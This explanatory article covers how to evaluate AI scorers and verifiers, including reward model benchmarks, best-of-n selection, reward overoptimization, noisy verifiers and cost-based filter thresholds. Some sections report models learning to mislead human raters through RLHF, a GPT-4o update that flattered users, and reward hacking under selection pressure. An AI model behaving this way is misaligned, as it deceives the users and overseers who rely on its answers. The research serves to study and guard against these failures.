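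The area under the precision-recall curve is not always a better measure than the area under the ROC curve when events are rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reject that common belief in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, and warn that the area under the precision-recall curve can unduly favour improvements for groups in which positives are more common. If harmful outputs were more frequent in English than in Thai, for example, developers who relied on this measure might improve the detector for English and neglect Thai. Developers who know what false positive rate they can accept can compare the detectors' recall at that rate instead of using either area, separately for each language.

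### Three meanings of "hit rate"

In signal detection theory, "hit rate" means recall. The harm detector in the example has a hit rate of 95% in this sense.

For rankings, the hit rate often means the share of questions for which at least one of the top k candidates is good. In the wine stain example, ranking by quality alone put the bleach recipe first and the good washing instructions second, which is a miss for k = 1 and a hit for k = 2. A larger k makes a hit more likely, so the hit rate for k = 5 is a poor measure of a system that shows only its top answer.

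Community Notes uses a third definition for notes written by AI systems:

hit rate = (helpful notes − not helpful notes) / (helpful + not helpful + undecided notes)

X uses the hit rate to decide how many notes an AI writer may submit. Suppose 100 notes end up as 25 helpful, 5 not helpful and 70 undecided. The hit rate is (25 − 5)/100, or 20%. X shows only the helpful notes widely, so the public sees 25% of them. Of the 30 notes that received a verdict, 25 were rated helpful, or 83%. Someone who read only that last figure might not realise that three quarters of the notes never reached the public.

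The hit rate depends heavily on how undecided notes are counted. According to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, the calculation leaves out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings, so that writers don't lose credit for working on posts that few people see. Across the platform, 54% of undecided notes have fewer than ten ratings. If that share applied to the example, 38 of the 70 undecided notes would drop out, and the hit rate would rise from 20% to 32% without any change in the notes. Deleted notes still count in the total, so a writer can't use deletion to erase its failures from the record.

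### Testing a ranking

Researchers test a ranking by comparing its order with the correct one, because a ranking doesn't accept or reject anything. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the scorer gives the better candidate the higher score, and guessing gives 50%. Best-of-k accuracy is the share of questions for which the scorer ranks the best of k candidates first, and guessing gives 25% when k is four.

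The two measures can differ a lot. Suppose the right order for the stain answers is A (the full washing instructions), B ("Wash the shirt"), D (the fact about grape skins) and C (the bleach recipe). A scorer that orders them B, A, D, C gets five of the six pairs right but doesn't put the best answer first. One that orders them A, C, D, B gets three pairs right but does put the best answer first. For a system that shows one answer, the second scorer does better on this question.

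*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a standard set of test questions for reward models, mostly uses best-of-4 accuracy. Most prompts come with one right answer and three wrong ones. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas, and about 70% of them come from real chatbot conversations that earlier benchmarks had not used. One area, "Ties", instead has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly preferring one right answer to another.

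Reward models score about 20 points lower on average on RewardBench 2 than on the first RewardBench. The model with the highest average, 84.1%, comes from the Skywork series that Liu and colleagues trained. It scored 98.4% on a part of the test where the wrong answers didn't address the question, but only 66.3% where a correct answer had to follow an exact instruction, such as avoiding the letter "u". Developers who need a reward model to judge whether answers follow exact instructions would learn little from the average.

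Other tests compare a scorer's preferences with choices people make in real use. In *UXBench Pro*, Hong, Lei and colleagues (2026) collected 800 pairs of answers from an AI assistant's logs. For some pairs, the assistant had offered both answers and the user picked one. For others, the user had asked for a new answer, and the researchers assumed the user preferred it, which may not always be true.

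| Scorer | Agreement with the user's choice |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% |
| General-purpose reward model | 57% |
| Language models asked to judge | 55% to 65% |
| Best reward model trained on this kind of feedback | 77% |
| Human annotators | 83% |

Even the human annotators disagreed with the users in about one case in six, so 100% is not a realistic target. Some of the gap between the best reward model and the annotators came from users' tastes. When the researchers gave that model a short user profile, including details such as age group and education, its agreement with users rose to 82%. Nearly all the improvement was on pairs that differed in style or in how well they fitted the user's long-term preferences.

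### How well do benchmark scores predict results in use?

A benchmark is useful to developers mainly if reward models that score higher on it also choose better answers in practice. Malik and colleagues tested this with 113 reward models, each of which chose one of 16 answers to each question from seven existing tests of skills such as mathematics, coding and factual knowledge. The correlation between the benchmark scores and the quality of the chosen answers was 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 would be none. This is strong evidence that the benchmark can separate good reward models from poor ones, but weaker evidence that it can separate two leading models with similar scores, because a high correlation is easier to reach when the models vary widely in quality.

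The benchmark was much worse at predicting how well a reward model would work in training, where developers adjust a chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Malik and colleagues trained chatbots this way with 17 reward models. The lowest-scoring reward models gave worse results, but those with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good chatbots. Some of the top scorers often failed to improve the chatbot because they had been built from a different base model than the chatbot. So the reward model with the best benchmark score may be a sensible choice for picking among finished answers but a bad one for training.

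Earlier results were also mixed. *RM-Bench* (2024) reports that reward models with higher scores on its benchmark chose better answers in coding and mathematics. But *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, those with higher scores on the first RewardBench tended to produce worse chatbots when used in training.

Benchmarks of personal taste have had less success. For *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of answers that were both of good general quality, but only one met a particular user's needs. They ranked six reward models by their benchmark scores and by how well they picked the best of 16 answers. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.26. When the researchers used the same models for training, it was 0.37. Two older benchmarks did worse, with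 correlations between 0.03 and 0.14.

Ma and colleagues describe the link as strong and note that they measured each model's accuracy on hundreds of pairs or more. That makes each model's score reliable, but it doesn't make the comparison between the two rankings reliable, because that comparison includes only six models. With so few, a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant by the usual test. Their benchmark may be better than the older ones, but these results can't establish that it predicts success in use.

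A benchmark can also leave out something that developers care about. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) compared the benchmark scores of reward models with their results on tests of social bias, and found that models with higher scores were not always less biased.

### When the test contains the wrong mistakes

Every test of a scorer needs some wrong answers, and the kind of wrong answer can change which scorer ranks first. *When Video Verifier Scores Mislead* (Weng and Huang, 2026) studied this with video verifiers, models that judge whether a statement matches a video. For each of 400 videos, a verifier had to choose between a true statement and a false one.

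In one video, a phone comes into view near some jars. The true statement was that the jars are partly hidden when the phone first appears. One false statement was that the phone never appears, and another was that the jars are fully visible at that moment. The verifier can reject the first false statement just by detecting the phone, but to reject the second it must also check the jars.

Weng and Huang tested four models, each in two modes, answering immediately or writing out its reasoning first. They then repeatedly chose the best of these eight options on 320 videos and tested the choice on the other 80. The model InternVL, answering immediately, always won when they chose by accuracy against denials, but a version of another model, Qwen, always won when they chose by accuracy against wrong details.

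On new videos with wrong details, the first selection method led to 54.1% accuracy and the second to 63.0%, a difference of 8.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 15.3). Guessing would give 50%. InternVL had probably scored highest on the test with denials partly because it could reject about 75% of them without the videos.

To find out which test was more realistic, the researchers examined 100 wrong answers from a separate model that answers questions about videos. Of these, 73 got a detail wrong, three denied the event, and 24 had other kinds of mistakes. The researchers also had this model write five answers per video and used the verifiers to pick one.

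| How the answer was chosen | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| First answer, with no verifier | 44% |
| InternVL, the choice based on denials | about 48% |
| Qwen, the choice based on wrong details | about 53% |
| A perfect choice among the five | about 72% |

Using the unrealistic test to choose the verifier therefore lost about half of the possible improvement. The exact size of this loss is uncertain, partly because only one model wrote the answers. Also, the gap was 4.8 points and not statistically significant on a single split of the videos into two halves, although it was in the same direction on every split the researchers tried.

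A low score can also mislead. In another experiment, the verifiers judged accounts of where an object went in a game with three shuffled cups, or of how a set of switches changed. When they answered immediately, they did little better than chance at spotting an account that began and ended correctly but went wrong in between. In a related test, three of the four models' scores rose from under 10% to at least 70% when they wrote out their reasoning. On the ordinary videos, though, writing out the reasoning did not significantly improve the results and sometimes made them worse. The researchers recommend testing a verifier on the kind of mistake it will face in use.

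Similarly, if every bad stain answer in a test resembled the fact about grape skins, the test would show whether a scorer can recognise an irrelevant answer, but not whether it can recognise the bleach recipe.

### What feedback from users leaves out

Feedback from real use avoids some of these problems, but users can only react to what they see. In the example with a million outputs, users might complain about some of the five harmful outputs that got through. Nobody will complain about any particular output among the 9,999 good ones that the harm detector blocked, because nobody saw them. Developers who count complaints would therefore think the filter makes almost no mistakes.

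Developers can correct part of this by having people review a random sample of blocked outputs. In a sample of 1,000, reviewers would find about nine harmful outputs, which is enough to show that precision is very low. A random sample of shown outputs would be far less useful, since only about one in 200,000 is harmful. To estimate recall, they would need another way to find harmful outputs.

Community Notes has the same gap. Its largest AI writer discards drafts that its own checks reject, and it can delete a published note after as few as three ratings if a model predicts that the note will fail. Volunteers never rate the discarded drafts and can't add ratings to the deleted notes, so nobody finds out how many would have succeeded. The developers partly solved this problem for an earlier step, in which a model predicts which posts are worth a note. They tested the predictions against notes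 by other writers, who may have written about posts that the model would have skipped.

Even when users see an output, most don't rate it. In a sample of 40,000 conversations for *UXBench*, Hong and colleagues found only 65 explicit dislikes, but more than 10,000 cases in which users repeated their question and nearly 5,000 in which they rephrased it. Some of those users were probably unhappy with the answer, but others may have had different reasons. Developers therefore can't treat every repeated question as a dislike, or every missing rating as approval.

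Approval doesn't mean that an answer is correct either. Someone who reads the bleach recipe may press "like" before trying it. For *UXBench Pro*, Hong and colleagues selected cases from conversations with negative feedback. Factual errors were the main problem in only 6.8% of these cases, while answers that were too long, incomplete or missed the user's intention made up 63.8%. Factual errors may have been less common, but users can also only complain about the errors they notice. An acceptance test that learns from such feedback may therefore get better at recognising answers that please people, but not much better at recognising false ones.

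### How many cases it takes to find a rare mistake

Suppose a harm detector catches every harmful output in a test. Its true miss rate could still be above zero, because the test may have been too small to include a case that it would miss. If the miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses in n harmful cases is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest miss rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

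(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

| Harmful cases tested, with no misses | Highest plausible miss rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

A single miss raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 would then take about 47,000 cases.

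Only truly harmful cases count towards n. If 100 in every million outputs are harmful, developers would need about 300 million outputs to collect 30,000 harmful ones, and people would still have to find them. Developers would probably have to write or generate most of the cases instead, which brings back the problem that Weng and Huang found. The detector may do well on invented cases and miss the ones that occur in real use.

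The same calculation applies to false positives, except that developers need good outputs, which are much easier to collect. Small tests still leave a lot of uncertainty. The *COGNIT-Guard* detector flagged one of 238 harmless cases, a false positive rate of 0.4%, but with so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 2%. In the example with 999,900 good outputs, a filter would block about 4,200 of them at the measured rate and about 20,000 at 2%.

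The 3/n rule also assumes that the cases are independent. Developers could turn 300 dangerous requests into 30,000 test cases by rewording each one 100 times. But if the detector treats all versions of a request alike, they have tested only 300 independent cases, and finding no misses would show a miss rate below 1%, not 0.01%.

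## Why does choosing the best of many outputs also select mistakes?

A scorer that rarely makes a bad mistake can do well on a test and still select poor outputs when a system uses it to choose among many. In best-of-n, which shows the highest-scoring of n candidates, adding candidates can raise the top score but never lower it. The quality of the winner may not rise with the score. A candidate can come first because it is good or because the scorer overrates it, and a larger pool is more likely to contain one that the scorer badly overrates.

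Suppose 49% of a model's answers to the wine stain question are good, 49% are harmless but useless, and 2% recommend mixing bleach and ammonia. The scorer correctly ranks every good answer above every useless one, but ranks the dangerous answers above both. The system then shows a good answer only if at least one of the n candidates is good and none is dangerous, which has a probability of 0.98^n − 0.49^n.

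| Candidates | Shows a good answer | Shows a useless answer | Shows the bleach recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 49% | 2% |
| 4 | 86% | 6% | 8% |
| 16 | 72% | under 0.1% | 28% |
| 100 | 13% | under 0.1% | 87% |

Going from one candidate to four helps a great deal, but by 100 candidates the system nearly always shows the bleach recipe. The average top score rises throughout, so developers who watched only the score would see steady progress. An ordinary test might not reveal the problem either, because the scorer would correctly order 92% of the pairs drawn from this model in which the two answers are of different kinds.

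Selection does less damage when the scorer's errors are moderate and affect all kinds of answers alike. Suppose quality and error are independent and follow the same bell curve. With 16 candidates, the winner's score is on average about 2.5 standard deviations of quality above the mean, but half of that lead is error, so its quality is about 1.25 above the mean. Adding candidates still improves the winner's average quality, but by less than the rise in its score.

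### How far selection moves the outputs

Developers often want to know how much best-of-n changes what a model produces, because a system that departs far from the original model may lose some of its abilities. The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For each output that best-of-n shows, it takes the natural logarithm of the ratio between the output's probability under best-of-n and its probability under ordinary sampling, then averages these logarithms. The unit is the nat. The usual formula is:

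KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16, the divergence is ln 16 − 15/16, or about 1.8 nats. Since e^1.8 is about 6, a typical output chosen by best-of-16 is about six times as probable as it would be in a single sample. The divergence grows slowly with n, from 0.6 nats at n = 4 to 3.6 at n = 100.

The formula follows from how a candidate wins. If one of the n candidates scores higher than a share u of the model's ordinary outputs, it wins only when the other n − 1 all score lower, which has a probability of u^(n−1). Any of the n candidates could be that output, so best-of-n multiplies the output's ordinary probability by n × u^(n−1). With n = 16, an output at the very top becomes 16 times as likely, and one in the middle becomes about 2,000 times less likely. The average of ln u over the winners is −1/n, so the average of ln(n × u^(n−1)) is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

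*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this formula, which many papers have treated as exact, is in general only an upper bound. The paper gives the example of a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n can at most double the probability of the better output, so the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n becomes. At n = 16, the formula gives more than twice that.

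The formula is nearly exact when every possible output is so unlikely that the n candidates almost never include duplicates. Beirami and colleagues prove that the error is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability of the most likely output. If that probability is one in 100,000, the error at n = 16 is below 0.005 nats. Long answers to open questions usually meet this condition, but one-word answers such as "yes" or "no" don't. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) also gives the formula as an upper bound.

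Beirami and colleagues also show that the winner of best-of-n beats a single ordinary output at most n/(n + 1) of the time, or 94% for n = 16, as judged by the same scorer that chose the winner. Neither formula depends on whether the scorer is right, so a system that has learned to show the bleach recipe can have moved as far from the original model as one that has learned to show good washing advice.

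### Why wrong answers pile up on hard problems

Some systems use an acceptance test instead of a ranking and keep generating until a candidate passes. A false positive is then a wrong answer that the test accepts. Suppose the test accepts every correct answer and 5% of the wrong ones. On an easy problem, where half of 1,000 candidates are correct, 500 correct answers and 25 wrong ones pass, so about 5% of the accepted answers are wrong. On a hard problem, where only 1% of the candidates are correct, 10 correct answers and about 50 wrong ones pass, so about 83% of the accepted answers are wrong.

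If a is the share of candidates that are correct and e is the share of wrong answers that the test accepts, then:

wrong share among accepted answers = (1 − a)e / [a + (1 − a)e]

The test's false positive rate is 5% on both problems. The wrong share is its false discovery rate, which depends on the base rate.

Extra attempts at any one problem give the system something to show more often, but they don't change the share of wrong answers. The results for the hard problem are below.

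| Attempts allowed | Shows a correct answer | Shows a wrong answer | Shows nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 94% |
| 16 | 11% | 52% | 37% |
| 100 | 17% | 83% | 0.2% |

More attempts produce more correct answers, but for each extra one, the user gets about five wrong answers where the system would otherwise have reported that it had none.

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mining or Synthesis?* that an answer is more likely to be wrong when it passes only after many failures, because the problem is probably hard for the model. A test that accepts 5% of wrong answers would pass about one candidate in 20 even if the model could never solve the problem, so a single pass in 20 attempts is no evidence that the model can solve it. If we treat the observed pass rate as the true rate, the formula puts the share of passing answers that are wrong at 5% for one pass in two attempts,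 37% for one in eight and 79% for one in 16.

Rao and colleagues checked the prediction on mathematics problems. The language model Qwen3-8B wrote up to eight answers to each problem, and a program accepted any answer whose final result matched the reference solution. The researchers grouped the problems by how many attempts it took to get both an accepted and a rejected answer. Three PhD mathematicians then examined 100 accepted answers from each group without knowing which group each answer came from. Two language models judged 1,000 accepted answers per group.

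| Who judged the accepted answers | 2 attempts | 3 to 4 attempts | 5 to 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians | 28% wrong | 35% wrong | 49% wrong |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 11.8% wrong | 18.4% wrong | 24.4% wrong |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 6.7% wrong | 9.5% wrong | 12.6% wrong |

With 100 answers per group, the increase from 28% to 35% could be chance, but the difference between 28% and 49% is too large to be. All three judges found the same upward trend. The mechanism in the formula may not be the only cause, because the program could also accept a larger share of wrong answers on hard problems than on easy ones.

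Even the easiest group had many false positives, probably because the program compares only the final result. In one published example, from another model, the answer reaches 2.414, close to the right value of √2 + 1, after its reasoning has broken down into strings of unrelated words. Someone who only needs the number might not mind, but a student who wants to learn the method would. In every group, the language models rejected far fewer answers than the mathematicians did, so developers who relied on these models to audit the program would have greatly overestimated its reliability.

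### When more candidates stop helping

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied this problem with ranking in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to rate huge numbers of outputs would have cost too much, so they used one reward model, the "gold standard", in place of human raters. They trained other reward models, the proxies, on its labels, used a proxy to choose outputs, and checked the choices against the gold standard.

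The gold score first rose with the amount of selection and then fell. For best-of-n, the results fitted a simple curve:

gain in gold score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β depend on factors such as the size of the proxy. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that value. With α = 1 and β = 0.3, the gain would peak at about 43 candidates and reach zero at about 180,000. The decline can be this slow because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n.

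Gao and colleagues found a similar relationship between the proxy and gold scores when they trained a model against the proxy instead of selecting among its outputs. A larger writing model gained less from this training, but the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about the same. The gold scores also came from an imperfect model, so the curve for human judgement could differ. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites later work that found the same rise and fall with a training method that uses no separate reward model.

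A reward model can be accurate on average and still lead best-of-n to choose mistakes. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove that in bad cases the loss from best-of-n is at least proportional to √n × ε, up to a ceiling, where ε measures the reward model's typical error. To see where the square root comes from, suppose that a scorer judges 99 outputs in 100 perfectly and overrates the remaining one by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its mean squared error is 0.0025, the same as if it were off by 0.05 on every output, because the error is ten times (√100) as large but 100 times as rare. Yet a pool of 100 candidates has a 63% chance of containing at least one overrated output.

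*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) describes which scorers cause a decline. When a question has a definite answer, best-of-n succeeds only if the highest-scoring correct candidate beats the highest-scoring incorrect one. With two candidates, this depends on whether a correct answer usually outscores an incorrect one, but with thousands it depends on which group produces more of the extremely high scores, meaning which distribution has the heavier upper tail. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves, the standard deviations determine which tail is heavier.

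| Which answers score higher on average | Whose scores vary more | Effect of more candidates on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | Keeps rising |
| Correct | Incorrect | Rises, then falls |
| Incorrect | Correct | Falls, then rises |
| Incorrect | Incorrect | Keeps falling |

In the case where accuracy rises and then falls, the turning point is roughly:

n* = exp[(difference between the averages)² / (2 × (difference between the standard deviations)²)]

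Suppose correct answers score one point higher on average than incorrect ones, and their scores have a standard deviation of 1. If the standard deviation for incorrect answers is 1.5, n* is about 7. If it is 1.25, n* is about 3,000. A scorer can therefore be safe at any number of candidates a developer would realistically use, or harmful after ten, depending on how widely the scores of incorrect answers vary. Tests of average accuracy don't measure this variation.

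To see which case is common, Yano and colleagues took 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of a model and a mathematics or coding problem, and scored them with reward models that rank near the top of RewardBench 2. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of incorrect answers often varied more, and under those two conditions accuracy rises and then falls. On some sets of problems accuracy did fall as n grew, while on others it levelled off or improved slowly. The chance that at least one candidate was correct rose quickly throughout, so the problem was in choosing among candidates.

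They also suggest a rule for when to stop generating candidates. After the first 32, the system fits two overlapping bell curves to the scores, assumes that the higher one belongs to the correct answers, estimates n*, and stops at that number. With a reward model whose accuracy often declined, the rule gave more correct answers from fewer candidates on the problem sets where the decline occurred, but it did not improve accuracy elsewhere. The assumption about the two curves fails if the scorer gives wrong answers higher scores on average. An estimate of n* from a few dozen scores must also be rough, since a small change in the estimated spread can move it from 7 to 3,000. The theory covers only questions with a checkable answer, which leaves out most of what people ask chatbots.

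In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) propose a more direct method, HedgeTune, which looks for the amount of selection that gives the best true quality on a validation set that developers already have trustworthy judgements for. They also propose drawing the number of candidates at random from a Poisson distribution, which lets developers adjust the average strength of selection in small steps. In their experiments, these more cautious versions of best-of-n did significantly better than the ordinary one with little extra computation. However, the tuning depends on reliable validation judgements, and it will not reveal a blind spot that those judgements share with the scorer.

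### Combining several weak scorers

Another remedy is to use scorers that make different mistakes, so that if one overrates a candidate, the others are unlikely to. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) describes Weaver, a system that combines 33 reward models and language-model judges. Weaver turns each scorer's output into a yes-or-no vote and discards scorers that carry too little information. It then estimates how accurate the remaining scorers are from the pattern of their agreements, much as Dawid and Skene's method does for human raters, and gives the more accurate ones more weight. The researchers needed correct answers for only 1% of the questions, which they used to estimate how often the model's candidates were right.

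The language model Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question in four tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge.

| How the answer was chosen | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| Unweighted average of ten leading reward models | 69.1% |
| Most common answer | 72.2% |
| Single reward model with the best benchmark score | 72.7% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| A perfect choice among the 100 | 91.9% |

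Choosing answers with the best single reward model achieved less than a fifth of the possible improvement, while Weaver achieved more than four fifths. The unweighted average was barely better than taking the first answer, which suggests that adding scorers helps little if the poor ones count as much as the good ones. The comparison is not quite fair, since the average used ten scorers and Weaver could use 33. When the researchers gave both methods the same scorers, Weaver's lead shrank to between 2.4 and 10.1 percentage points.

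Running dozens of large models on every candidate takes a lot of compute, so the researchers trained one small model to imitate the combined score. It kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy with a small fraction of the compute. This makes the method more practical for a system that handles many similar questions, but the developers still have to run all the scorers to train the small model.

Weaver works best when the scorers' mistakes are independent, and they aren't always. The gains shrank as the researchers added scorers, which they attribute partly to shared biases on hard examples. Weaver also had trouble with a set of competition problems for which the model wrote very few correct answers, as the formula for acceptance tests would predict. If only 1% of candidates are correct, even a test that accepts just 1% of wrong answers will accept about as many wrong answers as correct ones.

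### When human approval is the faulty score

Replacing an unreliable reward model with human judges doesn't remove the problem, because people can overrate answers too. A system that selects or trains for their approval will find the answers they overrate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of training a chatbot to write answers that a reward model scores highly. They gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answer was correct, then compared those judgments with the known solutions.

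After the training, the model was better at convincing people that it was right, but no better at the tasks. People's false positive rate, the share of wrong answers they accepted, rose by 24.1% on a question-answering task and by 18.3% on a programming task. Nobody had trained the model to deceive, but convincing wrong answers earned as much reward as correct ones, and on difficult tasks they may be easier to write.

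More raters of the same kind would not solve this, because the same arguments would probably convince most of them too. More time, expert raters or tools that test the program could help, because they change which mistakes people notice. The experiment deliberately limited people's time, so the increase could be smaller where reviewers have an afternoon for each answer. But the limit is realistic for much commercial labelling, and it is longer than a user typically spends before pressing "like".

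OpenAI ran into a related problem with ChatGPT. In April 2025 it released an update to the model GPT-4o and withdrew it within days because the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company later explained that it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, the episode doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings. But people tend to like being agreed with, so one would expect their ratings to encourage it.

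### Why training tolerates errors that selection does not

A noisy score can still be good enough for training. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained language models to write short Python programs. For each problem, the model wrote a group of programs, unit tests scored them, and training made the model more likely to write programs like those that scored above the group's average. They then corrupted the scores on purpose. Each group had a set probability of having all its passes and failures swapped.

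| Groups with reversed results | Change in score on new problems, compared with no corruption |
|---|---|
| Up to 20% | Within 1 percentage point |
| 25% | 1.4 points lower |
| 30% | 2.0 points lower |
| 40% or more | Substantially lower |

The model in these runs, Qwen3 8B, scored about 49% before training and 89% after training without corruption, so even at 30% corruption it kept nearly all of the improvement. The estimates are imprecise. The test had only 90 problems, and at 20% corruption the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. A small experiment with science questions gave similar results, but with only one training run at each corruption level.

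Training can work despite so many errors because it averages over many groups. If 20% of groups have reversed scores, 80% of the adjustments push the model the right way and 20% push it the wrong way, so the average push is still in the right direction, at 60% of full strength. In general the strength is 1 − 2p, where p is the share of reversed groups, so it reaches zero only at 50%. A system that selects one output to show does no such averaging. If an error puts a wrong answer in first place, the user gets the wrong answer, and correct scores on other questions don't make up for it. Selection also picks the highest-scoring candidate in the pool, and overrated candidates are concentrated among the high scores.

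The averaging works only for errors that vary at random. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time the model attempted a problem, so the model could never learn to exploit them. A real scorer tends to make the same mistake every time, as with the bleach recipe. The researchers also tried replacing the unit tests with a judge, a language model that guessed whether a program would pass. The trained model scored 87% with a 30-billion-parameter judge, but with a 4-billion-parameter judge it peaked at 70% and then fell to 65%, while the scores from the judge kept rising. The researchers ran each judge only once and can't say which of the smaller judge's errors caused the decline, but it looks like the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues described.

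Rao and colleagues also tested persistent errors, and large pools did better than their theory suggests. They replaced 20% of the reference answers in a set of mathematics problems with "0", so that an answer of zero would count as correct. With 16 attempts per problem, the model produced an answer that matched the false reference in 28.1% of cases, against 4.3% with two attempts. Yet after four rounds of training, the version with 16 attempts solved 19.1% of the test problems, while the version with two attempts solved only 12.7%. Without the false references, they had solved 20.7% and 21.7% respectively. The researchers attribute the poor result with two attempts to a lack of usable training examples, since many problems produced no accepted answer. This shortage apparently did more harm than the additional false positives from the larger pool.

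Their own method avoids the choice between the two. It makes two attempts and, if both fail, shows the model its mistake and the reference answer and asks for a corrected solution. A check then discards solutions whose reasoning doesn't lead to the answer. With the false references, the method reached 20.4%, slightly more than 16 attempts did. The method needs a reference answer for each problem, so it can help to prepare training data but can't choose an answer to a user's new question.

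None of this establishes whether false positives or false negatives do more damage in training. Plesner and colleagues tried unequal rates of the two, but their design could not separate the effects. If the corruption turns every failing program in a group into a pass, or every passing program into a failure, all the programs have the same score and the model learns nothing from the group. The researchers cite other work in which reducing false negatives improved training on mathematics, where a checker may reject a correct answer because it is written in an unexpected form. They also cite a dispute over whether some models can learn even from incorrect rewards, in which Zhu and Kang (2026) argue in a rebuttal that noisy data does real harm.

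## How do the costs of errors set the threshold?

A filter needs a threshold, and the right one depends on how much worse one mistake is than the other. Suppose a harm detector estimates the probability p that an output is harmful. Let B be the cost of blocking a good output and M the cost of a miss, which is a harmful output that reaches a user. Blocking is a mistake only if the output is good, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × B. Showing is a mistake only if the output is harmful, so its expected cost is p × M. Blocking is cheaper when (1 − p) × B is less than p × M, which gives the rule:

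block when p > B / (B + M)

Elkan (2001) derives this rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* and points out that the threshold depends only on the relative size of the costs, so doubling both doesn't change it.

| How bad a miss is, compared with blocking a good output | Block when p exceeds |
|---|---|
| Equally bad | 0.5 |
| 10 times as bad | 0.09 |
| 100 times as bad | 0.0099 |
| 10,000 times as bad | 0.0001 |

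In the last row, the system blocks many outputs that are almost certainly good. In Elkan's example, a bank refuses a large card payment that is probably legitimate, because the bank would lose the whole sum if the payment were fraudulent. The loss grows with the payment, so the bank needs less evidence to refuse $5,000 than $5. A chatbot's filter could likewise use a lower threshold for answers about drug doses than for those about film plots.

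An acceptance test estimates the probability q that an output is good, and the rule is the mirror image:

show when q > M / (M + B)

If a miss is 10,000 times as bad, the test should accept only outputs with q above about 0.9999. This is the same decision as before, since q is 1 − p. Both rules have the cost of a false positive in the numerator, but a false positive is a blocked good output for the harm detector and a bad output let through for the acceptance test. A developer who is told that "false positives are 100 times as bad" and applies this to the wrong kind of check will set the threshold at 0.99 instead of 0.01.

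The costs also determine whether a detector is worth using. The detector in the earlier example let through 5 of 100 harmful outputs and blocked 9,999 of 999,900 good ones. The totals below assume that blocking a good output costs 1.

| Cost of a miss | Show everything | Use the detector | Block everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,049 | 999,900 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10,499 | 999,900 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 14,999 | 999,900 |
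| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 59,999 | 999,900 |

The detector prevents 95 misses but blocks 9,999 good outputs, so it is worth using only if a miss is more than about 105 times as bad as blocking a good output. Whether a precision of 0.9% is acceptable therefore depends on how much harm the detector prevents.

Each cost in the formula is the difference that blocking makes. If a user could find the same harmful instructions in a minute with a search engine, blocking them prevents less harm, and M is smaller. Elkan warns that people often measure costs from inconsistent starting points. One widely used set of loan data puts the cost of refusing a good customer at 1, for the lost profit, but the cost of accepting one at 0, even though the bank earns that profit. The threshold is still correct, because the difference is 1 either way, but total costs for different groups of customers are no longer comparable.

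### Why the probabilities must be calibrated

A scorer is calibrated if its probabilities match how often outputs are harmful. For example, about 1% of the outputs to which it gives a 1% chance of harm should be harmful. Setting the threshold by how bad each error is depends on calibration. Suppose a miss is 100 times as bad as a wrongly blocked output, so the system blocks anything with more than about a 1% chance of harm. If the scorer gives a 0.1% chance to a group of outputs and 2% of them are harmful, the system will show them all when it should block them.

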